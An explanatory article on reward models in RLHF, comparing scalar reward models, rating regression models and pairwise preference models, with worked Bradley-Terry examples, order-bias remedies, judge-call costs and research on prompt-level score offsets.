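# Preference models and scalar reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

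## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the language model further.

This second model, the learned judge, comes in two main designs. A scalar reward model takes one answer and returns a number. A pairwise preference model takes two answers to the same request and returns the probability that a person would prefer the first. Which design is more suitable depends on what the human judgments contain and how training uses them.

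*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists three ways to turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, is for tasks where nobody can write such a check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of writing an engaging story, where no program can test the creativity, pace or plot, but a reader can say which of two stories is better.

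### The pipeline, step by step

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is the text the model writes back. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call the model in this role the policy. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the end of supervised fine-tuning, and training limits how much the policy differs from it.

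The method began outside language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Some 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then extended it to requests of every kind and produced InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Their recipe is still the standard way to explain RLHF:

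1. Labellers write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the developers train the model to imitate them. The result is both the starting policy and the reference policy.
2. The model writes several responses to each prompt in a second set, which held 33,000 prompts.
3. A labeller says which response is better. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
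4. The developers train a judge on these pairs. InstructGPT used a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters.
5. The policy writes responses to prompts that carry no human labels, the judge scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm here was PPO, short for proximal policy optimization.

Developers can then repeat the last four steps, with fresh comparisons of the improved policy's responses.

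In early results, labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In the summarization work, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training. Some later methods use fewer than the five steps. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a family of direct methods, starting with direct preference optimization (DPO), that update the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.

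### From choices to scores

A labeller's choice is not a number, so the fourth step needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to estimate the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. Suppose that a reward model r gives the scores r(x, A) and r(x, B) to two responses A and B to the prompt x. The model then assumes that

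P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

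To train the reward model, developers minimize a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions are poor. For each comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

With the earlier scores of 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and about 1.31 if the labeller chose the other one. The push on the two scores is nearly three times as strong in the second case. These pushes balance out over many comparisons. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. More disagreement between labellers therefore leads to a smaller gap between the scores.

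Two early papers refined the basic method. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each response appeared in several closely related pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one option is far better.

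### The training objective

The last step of the pipeline looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts x and the policy's responses y, π_ref is the reference policy, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's. The reward term pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly. The KL term, weighted by β, keeps responses varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

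Stiennon and colleagues took the score of each response and subtracted β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. They used a β of 0.05, so a response that the policy had made ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy lost about 0.12 points. This is small compared with the one-point gap that corresponds to a 73% preference, but the penalty still matters because OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that optimizing the learned reward too hard eventually makes the summaries worse.

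### Why people compare instead of grading

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, but Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid asking people for one because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. People use grading scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the average grade ranged from 2.30 for the strictest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous. One annotator gave the extreme grades of 1 or 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. When the annotators compared pairs instead, their individual rankings came closer to the group's (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for grades). The gain is modest, since the two ranges overlap a good deal. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparing was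 also faster than grading, though captions are much simpler to judge than a long answer to an open question.

For language model responses, grades and direct comparisons seem to measure different things, so comparing is not simply a less noisy way of grading. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected grades from 1 to 7 and, separately, direct comparisons of the same responses. For human annotators, the order implied by the grades disagreed with the direct comparison in 58% of cases. Some of this disagreement comes from ties, because the count includes every pair where one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and the mismatches were concentrated among responses of similar quality. But annotators also attended to different qualities in each format, giving higher grades to denser responses but favouring accuracy when they saw two responses side by side.

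Choosing the better of two responses doesn't show how much better it was, so many projects ask for a graded comparison. Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia had three to five annotators judge each pair in their dataset, with six options running from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and a seventh for when neither was valid. But according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley–Terry loss and stores any ratings separately.

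### How often labellers agree

Even comparisons are noisy. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. In the summarization work, labellers agreed 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement there ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient labellers on the easiest.

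Newer agreement figures are not obviously better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hired 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, to compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts. The pairs were deliberately hard to judge, because the researchers kept only the two best reports for each question. Since the material has become harder to tell apart, the figure doesn't show that people have become no better at these comparisons since 2022.

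Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any judge that learns from their labels, but that seems too low. Each label is a majority vote of three experts, and a judge that always predicted the more likely verdict would match the majority more often than one expert matches another. The summarization data also suggest this. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%.

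Some of the noise comes from people changing their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons after three days and picked the same response only 68% of the time. The estimate is rough because it comes from 75 comparisons, but participants were, as expected, more consistent when their preference was stronger. They repeated 74% of the choices they had marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". Close calls also explain much of the disagreement in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), where five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. When two annotators differed, 63% of the time one had declared a tie and the other had picked a winner.

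Some datasets have much higher reported agreement, usually because of filtering. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They calculated it after keeping the three annotations per pair that agreed best and discarding pairs on which even those three diverged widely. The figure therefore measures agreement within the filtered dataset rather than how often people agree when they first compare two responses.

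### Relative data, absolute rewards

Each record in such a dataset shows which of two responses a person preferred for a given prompt. Standard reinforcement learning instead needs one number for each response. The Bradley–Terry model provides these scores, but their zero point is arbitrary because adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the demonstrations written by labellers averaged zero.

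This mismatch raises the question of whether the judge should produce free-standing scores at all. Supporters of comparing responses only within a prompt have four arguments:

- Labellers only ever compare responses to the same prompt, so the data carry no information about how responses to different prompts rank against each other.
- The policy update makes some responses to a prompt more likely at the expense of other responses to that prompt, so it needs only the differences between them.
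- A win probability cannot exceed 1, so it works better with the KL penalty than a score that can grow without limit.
- A judge that reads two responses together can weigh them directly against each other, so its verdicts are more accurate than those of a judge that scores each one alone.

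## Three kinds of judge and how to tell them apart

Besides scalar reward models and pairwise preference models, developers use rating regression models, which have the same structure as scalar reward models but learn from grades. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) built all three from the same language model and the same prompts and responses. Their annotators graded each response on a five-point scale, then chose the better of two responses and wrote down why. The researchers trained the rating regression model on the grades, the scalar reward model on the choices, and the pairwise model on the written reasons.

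### Inputs, outputs and losses

A rating regression model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns s(x, y), a prediction of the grade g that annotators gave. Its loss is the squared error:

loss = (s(x, y) − g)².

If annotators rated a response's helpfulness 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, the loss is 0.25 when the model predicts 2.5 and 100 when it predicts 13. The grades therefore fix the zero point and the size of a unit, so an output of 3 means annotators would probably give the response a 3.

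A scalar reward model takes the same input and produces the same kind of output. In both models, one added layer turns the language model's internal state at the end of the response into a number. But the scalar reward model is trained on choices between two responses, using the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

A scalar reward model trained on comparisons gives each response its own score. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

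Differences between scores have a fixed meaning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the scores themselves "not directly meaningful" but convert a one-point difference into about 174 Elo points. When they checked their model for gender bias, they looked at how much a sentence's score changed when, for example, "mother" replaced "father".

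Recording how strongly annotators preferred a response doesn't fix the zero point either. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues tried two losses that use the strength of preference m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". With Δ as the gap between the two scores, −log σ(Δ − m) encourages a wider gap when the preference is stronger, and −m · log σ(Δ) gives strong preferences more weight. Both losses still depend on the scores only through Δ. The team also trained some scalar reward models starting from a finished rating regression model. Their scores start between 0 and 4, but the comparison loss doesn't keep them in that range.

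A pairwise preference model takes a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and returns p(x, y₁, y₂), the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. Its loss is −log p(x, chosen, rejected). With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when p equals the true preference probability, according to *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). The paper describes this kind of model as a more expressive version of a scalar reward model.

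*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two designs by the log-odds that y₁ is preferred to y₂, log(p / (1 − p)). A scalar reward model gives each response its own score, so the log-odds are always the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). A pairwise model is more expressive because its log-odds can be any function of the two texts together.

| | Rating regression model | Scalar reward model | Pairwise preference model |
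|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt and one response | Prompt and one response | Prompt and two responses |
| Label | A grade | The preferred response | The preferred response |
| Output | A predicted grade | A number with no fixed zero | A probability |
| Loss | (s − g)² | −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) | −log p(chosen, rejected) |

Scalar reward models and pairwise preference models can learn from the same data, so the choice between them is about architecture, while choosing rating regression changes what to ask annotators. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, preferences and differences in helpfulness grades have a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same grade, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Rating regression gives both responses in such a pair the same target, so it misses the preference that a comparison would record.

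### One name for two models

The term "preference model" has two incompatible meanings. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic use it for a scalar reward model. This usage goes back to an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which a preference model gives each text a single score r at its final token. The paper's loss, log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)), is the Bradley–Terry loss written another way.

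In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use "preference model" for a model that reads two responses and "reward model" for a model that reads one. Readers who confuse this usage with Anthropic's can take a claim to mean its opposite. For instance, Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model depends on which responses were in its training data, whereas a preference model essentially does not, because it receives both competing responses as input. In that argument, Anthropic's "preference model" counts as a reward model.

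Many recent papers, including *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), avoid the problem by calling judges "pointwise" or "pairwise". But "pointwise" covers both rating regression models and scalar reward models, so readers can't tell from the label whether the scores have a fixed zero.

### Tests and hard cases

Since names are unreliable, it's safer to ask how a judge behaves:

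- Can it score one response alone? Rating regression models and scalar reward models can. A pairwise preference model needs a second response.
- Can it express a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A? Single scores always line up in one order, so they cannot. A pairwise model can, because it judges each pair separately.
- Does swapping the order of the responses change the verdict? With separate scores, σ(r(A) − r(B)) and σ(r(B) − r(A)) always add up to 1. A pairwise model receives a different text when the order changes, so its two verdicts may conflict.

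All three questions have the same answers for rating regression models and scalar reward models, but the training loss distinguishes them. If adding ten to every score for one prompt changes the loss, the model is a rating regression model.

A language model instructed to grade a response from 1 to 10 scores one response alone, with no order to swap, so it isn't a pairwise preference model. Without further training, it doesn't quite fit either of the other two kinds, since its scale comes from the wording of the instruction and its general training. Training it on human grades would make it a rating regression model that writes its output as text.

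Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, instead used only pairs of responses to train a judge that reasons about one response and then grades it from 0 to 10. The judge earned a reward of 1 when it gave the better response in a pair the higher grade. Grades of 9 and 8 therefore earn the same reward as grades of 3 and 2, so this judge is in effect a scalar reward model, even though its output looks like a mark out of ten.

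A judge that reasons before grading may give the same response a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. To handle this, *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) samples several grades for each response in a pair, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to every combination of one grade from each response, and averages the results.

When a scorer's two outputs are subtracted, its type depends on whether it reads the responses separately or together. If it reads each response alone, the subtraction is the Bradley–Terry formula and the scorer is a scalar reward model. But *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a scorer that reads both responses together. It returns S(A, B) with A placed first and S(B, A) with B placed first, and the preference for A is S(A, B) − S(B, A). Both numbers depend on both texts, so this is a pairwise preference model and can express cycles. It has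 no score for A alone, although leaving the second slot empty is a workaround. Swapping the responses only flips the sign of the result, so the two orders always agree.

Some pairwise judges write a separate score for each response, such as 7 and 5. Each score can depend on the other response in the pair, even though it looks like a grade. The same response might get a 7 next to a weak response and a 5 next to a strong one.

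The answers to the three questions are mixed for the model in Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. It processes each response separately but represents it with several numbers instead of one. The simplest version uses two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds that response 1 beats response 2 are a₁b₂ − b₁a₂. Swapping the responses always flips the sign. If b is the same for every response, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. But if three responses lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with a probability of about 0.70, forming a cycle. A model that processes responses separately can therefore still produce cycles unless it reduces each response to a single number.

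### How developers build a pairwise judge

The simplest pairwise judge is a classifier. Developers join the prompt and the two responses into one text, with markers between the parts, and train a final layer to return a probability. A similar judge uses the language model's ordinary next-word prediction. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) ask the model in plain words whether one response is better than the other, and use the probability of "yes" against "no" as the verdict. They do this to keep the judge close to what the underlying language model already learned to do.

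A generative judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers have trained that reasoning in several ways. The pairwise model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* learned to reproduce the annotators' written reasons and then state which response is better. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge without human-written reasons. They built 22,000 pairs in which one answer was deliberately worse, for example because a model had answered a distorted version of the request. They then rewarded the judge for correct verdicts without prescribing the content of its reasoning.

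In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of creative writing first to imitate 1,000 critiques written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then on further pairs of responses, with a reward for each correct verdict. For each pair, the judge writes criteria suited to the task, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each response. The researchers reduced the reward when the judge scored the better response less than two points above the other, to make the judge more sensitive to small differences.

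A single run of a generative judge usually produces only a verdict, whereas a classifier gives a probability such as 0.7. Developers can get a rough probability from a generative judge by sampling several runs and counting the votes, but this multiplies the compute needed.

### Order bias and its remedies

If a judge gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B, it should give B a 30% chance of beating A when their order is swapped. Munos and colleagues assume this symmetry in their mathematics, but a real pairwise model isn't guaranteed to have it. Language models process text from left to right, so the model reads the second response in the context of the first but not the other way round.

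The resulting bias can be large. When Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet each pair in both orders, it gave the higher score to whichever response came first about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. People may have a milder bias in the opposite direction. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A scalar reward model can't learn a preference for one position, because its input doesn't include the position.

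The most common remedy is to train on both orders, either by shuffling the responses at random or by including each pair twice, once in each order. Xu and colleagues put both copies in the same training batch, so that favouring one position gives no advantage within an update. This helps, but according to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a classifier's verdicts remain highly asymmetric even after shuffling.

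Xu and colleagues therefore add a symmetry penalty to the loss. It is the squared difference between A's probability of winning when A comes first and when A comes second. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.16. They multiply the penalty by only 0.1 to preserve some difference between the positions.

Generative judges need a correction for position bias that works with plain verdicts. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a consistency reward, which the judge receives only if it picks the better response in both orders. Jia and colleagues track how often the judge favours each position within a batch. If it has been favouring the first response, they give correct verdicts for the second more weight in the update, and vice versa.

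Another option is to run the finished judge in both orders and average the two verdicts. In the example above, A gets (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6 and B gets 0.4. The two averages always add up to 1, and Xu and colleagues point out that two identical responses get exactly 0.5. Unlike training on both orders or adding a penalty, averaging guarantees symmetry, but it takes twice as many calls. It also hides the difference between a judge that finds two responses equally good and one that always picks the first, since both average 0.5. Jia and colleagues use a stricter rule to train their writing model, counting a win only if the response wins every vote.

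### From verdicts to rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, while a pairwise judge produces one for each pair. The most direct conversion is a win rate within a group. The policy writes N responses to the same prompt, the judge compares every pair, and each response's reward is the share of its rivals that it beats:

reward(i) = (number of responses that i beats) / (N − 1).

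A response that beats seven of its nine rivals gets 0.78. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as the gold standard for checking others that take less compute.

Win rates don't show how good the group is as a whole. Every comparison without a tie creates one win and one loss, so the average reward is 0.5 whether all ten responses are excellent or poor. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also computes rewards within a group, warns for this reason that a flat reward curve doesn't mean the policy has stopped improving. It measures progress with a separate test.

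To save compute, one can instead compare each response with a single anchor response and use its probability of beating the anchor as the reward. Xu and colleagues use a reference answer from the dataset as the anchor. *ArenaRL* uses the response the policy writes when it always chooses the most likely next word. Jia and colleagues pick one of the group's responses at random, then give +1 to each response that beats it and −1 to the others.

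The weakness of an anchor is that it separates responses only coarsely. If the reward is +1 for beating the anchor and −1 for losing to it, all the responses that beat it are tied. Probabilities or scores can break these ties, but the judge still never compares two new responses directly, and Zhang and colleagues found in *ArenaRL* that subtle differences between them can get lost.

A tournament restores some of those direct comparisons. In a simple knockout, two strong responses may meet in the first round, leaving one with a low rank. To prevent this, *ArenaRL* first ranks the responses by comparing them with the anchor. The top-ranked response then meets the lowest-ranked one, the second meets the second-lowest, and so on. The reward depends mainly on how far a response gets, and average scores from earlier matches break ties.

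Yang and colleagues repeat the tournament instead of seeding it. They shuffle the responses, split them into small groups and give a point to each response the judge sends on to the next round. After several tournaments, they rescale the points so that the best response has a reward of about 1 and the worst has 0.

One can also train a single-response model to imitate the pairwise judge. Xu and colleagues did this for an auxiliary part of their training, fitting scores so that the difference between a response's score and the anchor's matched the pairwise verdict. The resulting model takes little compute to run, but it can't reproduce any cycles in the original verdicts because it gives each response one score.

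### What the comparisons cost

For ten responses to one prompt, the number of calls to the judge is as follows:

| Method | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 10 | Not needed |
| All pairs | 45 | 90 |
| One outside anchor | 10 | 20 |
| Seeded knockout | 18 | 36 |

The 45 pairs come from N(N − 1)/2, with N = 10. The knockout figure assumes that the anchor is one of the ten responses, as in *ArenaRL*. Nine comparisons with the anchor establish the ranking, and nine more matches eliminate every response but the winner. The gap widens quickly as the group grows. A hundred responses need 100 separate scores but 4,950 pairwise comparisons, or 9,900 if each pair is judged in both orders.

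Each pairwise call contains two responses, so the number of calls understates the difference. When the judge compares every pair of ten responses in both orders, it processes 180 responses, compared with ten when it scores them separately. A generative judge also writes out its reasoning for each call. This may be practical for short answers, but *ArenaRL* is about agents that plan trips or research a topic over many steps, and the judge has to read the record of those steps as well as the final answer.

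A repeated tournament can take as many judge calls as comparing all pairs. Yang and colleagues generate eight responses to each prompt. A knockout with two responses per match takes seven calls, so four repeats take 28, the number of pairs among eight responses. If the judge instead reads four responses at once and picks two, a tournament takes only three calls, although each call is longer.

Two of the less common designs need far fewer calls than judging each pair separately. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* needs only ten calls for ten responses, because it processes each response once and then calculates all 45 verdicts with simple arithmetic. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a generative judge that reads the whole group in one call and returns a score for each response and a ranking. Song and colleagues caution that scores from judges of this type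 can shift when the other responses in the group change, so scores from different groups may not be comparable.

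## Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether a good answer to a tax question is better than a good poem. A reward model trained on those choices still gives each text a score, and the two scores look as if they were on the same scale.

### The prompt offset

Take any reward model r and add a number c(x) to its score for every response to the prompt x. This number is the prompt offset, and it can be 5 for one prompt and −20 for another. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the new scores r′ differ by

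r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂)

= (r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x))

= r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, doesn't change either, because it depends only on the sign of that difference. Best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, also selects the same response.

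Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the same proof and concludes that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt separately. The developers of InstructGPT shifted all scores by the same constant so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, but this doesn't determine the offset of one prompt relative to another.

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 3 and 2 to two responses to prompt A, and −1 and −2 to two responses to prompt B. Now add 5 to both scores for prompt B:

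| Response | Original score | Score with the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first response | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt A, second response | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt B, first response | −1 | 4 |
| Prompt B, second response | −2 | 3 |

Both versions predict that 73% of people prefer the first response to each prompt. But in the original version, both responses to prompt A score higher than both responses to prompt B. With the offset, the highest-scoring response is to B and the lowest-scoring is to A. Comparing responses to the same prompt therefore cannot show which version is right.

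### What trained offsets contain

Comparing scores for different prompts may still be informative in some cases. The proof shows only that many sets of offsets fit the training comparisons equally well. The set that training produces need not be random, because a single network scores every prompt. If the network has learned to give lower scores to responses with factual errors, then prompts whose responses often contain errors will have lower scores on average. The offset would then reflect a real difference in quality, even though the loss doesn't require it to.

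In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether trained offsets are useful. They pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and checked how helpful human annotators had found them. The main pool came from HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2. An annotator had graded each response from 0 to 4. The pool had 378 prompts with four responses each, so each reward model selected 454 of the 1,512 responses.

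Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected responses with average grades of 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would average 2.83, and selection by the human grades themselves would average 3.73. The raw scores were therefore clearly informative across prompts.

The researchers then removed most of the offset. For each prompt, two small language models wrote 12 further responses, and the researchers subtracted their average score from every candidate's score. This leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The average grade of the selection fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, though it should have risen if the offsets were only noise.

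For the model with the largest drop, subtracting the prompt averages replaced half of the selected responses. The removed responses had an average grade of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so the overall average fell by half the difference of 0.66, or 0.33. Across the six models, the new selections contained fewer responses to the prompts with the best candidates and more responses to the prompts with the worst.

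The three models trained on comparisons lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07, 0.13 and 0.15. Six models that also differ in their training data are too few to show that comparison-trained models generally lose more. But the result does show that offsets can be meaningful even when the training loss does not determine them.

The effect also appears on other datasets. On IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, subtracting the averages lowered the share of selected responses that followed the instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On summaries of news articles, the selected summaries covered less of the key content for five of the six models, though one of those five drops was within the margin of error. Subtracting the averages also worsened the selections of two Claude models that graded HelpSteer responses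 one at a time, by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

These results depend on what the selection is for. HelpSteer's annotators gave higher grades on average for some prompts than for others, and these differences account for about a quarter of the variation in their grades. Someone who wants the most helpful responses overall should use these differences. But someone building a training set may want responses that are good for their prompt, including hard prompts where every candidate is mediocre. Selecting by raw score would remove many of those prompts, while subtracting each prompt's average score first would keep some of them.

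### How far the offsets can mislead

The offsets reflect a good deal besides quality, since scores vary between prompts much more than human grades do. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for 45% to 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 26% for the human grades. On HelpSteer2, they account for 34% to 64% of the variation for the six main reward models and close to zero for the human grades.

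To see how well the offsets track quality, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each HelpSteer prompt's responses into two halves. They compared a model's average score on one half with the average human grade on the other. The correlation across prompts was 0.22 to 0.31. Human grades on the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models did fairly well given how noisy the grades are.

Prompt length is one of the irrelevant influences. When the researchers divided single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half, all 17 reward models and judges they checked gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half. For most of them, the gap was too large to be chance. Human grades did not clearly differ between the halves.

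This also means that a fixed score threshold can keep different shares of responses on different collections of prompts. A threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. A developer can therefore set a threshold on one collection of prompts and use it on similar ones, but needs to check it again on a new collection.

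Some offsets reflect bias. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. A widely used reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described the person as white or male.

The team wanted to train a policy to answer both prompts in a pair equally well, so they had to compare the rewards for the two. A gap between the average rewards could come from worse answers to one prompt or from a difference between the prompts' offsets. To separate these causes, they took the responses to the male prompt, changed the words that referred to a man so that they referred to a woman, and scored them under the female prompt, along with the responses written for it. Both sets of scores then had the same offset, which cancelled when they were compared. They also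 did the reverse, scoring reworded responses to the female prompt under the male prompt.

A panel of language models rated this method highest for equal treatment among the training methods that Demir and colleagues tried. The method does not need a common scale, but it works only when a response to one prompt also makes sense as a response to the other.

### Better pair accuracy, worse selection

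If useful offsets can arise by accident, training on them directly should do better. *Poolwise* also tests this, using the squared-error loss of a rating regression model. For a group of responses to one prompt, with scores s and grades g, the average loss splits into two parts:

average of (s − g)² = variance of the errors within the prompt + (average s − average g)².

Suppose two responses to a prompt have grades of 3 and 1, and the model gives them scores of 13 and 11. The model gets the difference between the responses exactly right, so its errors have no variance and the first part is 0. But its average score is 10 higher than the average grade, so the second part is 10 squared, or 100.

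Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same model. One used the full loss. Another used the full loss but shuffled the average grades between prompts, so that the target for each prompt's level was usually wrong. The last left out the second part of the loss, which made it as indifferent to prompt offsets as the Bradley–Terry loss. All three used the same 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and the same settings, with five training runs each. The researchers tested them on 1,123 new prompts, again selecting the top 30% of responses. For the models with 1.7 billion parameters, the results were:

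| Training loss | Pair accuracy | Average grade of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt averages | 0.753 | 3.35 |
| Shuffled prompt averages | 0.747 | 3.23 |
| No prompt averages | 0.761 | 3.23 |

The model without prompt averages was the best at ranking responses to the same prompt, but the responses it selected had grades 0.118 points lower than those selected by the model with correct averages. This difference is about an eighth of the range between random selection (2.85) and selection by the human grades (3.81). With a smaller model of 0.6 billion parameters, the version without averages again had higher pair accuracy (0.742 against 0.734), but the responses it selected had grades 0.095 points lower. The model with correct averages selected better responses in all five runs at both sizes.

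This shows that pair accuracy can't detect a difference that matters for filtering. Popular tests of reward models, such as RewardBench, have the same limitation because they measure how well a model picks the best of several responses to the same prompt. The differences in pair accuracy are too small to be evidence that better ranking within prompts harms selection.

Another calculation in the paper suggests that errors in the overall level of scores for each prompt harm filtering more than errors in ranking responses within a prompt. The researchers kept the six existing models' rankings within each HelpSteer prompt but used the human grades to decide how many responses to take from each prompt. This would have raised the average grade of the selected responses by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06. These figures are upper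 bounds because the researchers used the same grades to select the responses and to judge the result.

Better data selection has not yet been shown to produce a better language model. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained one policy on data selected by raw scores and another on data selected after subtracting each prompt's average score. Neither policy outperformed the other, but the two judges gave the same verdict in both orders for at most 27% of the prompts, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

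### Fixing the scale with ratings

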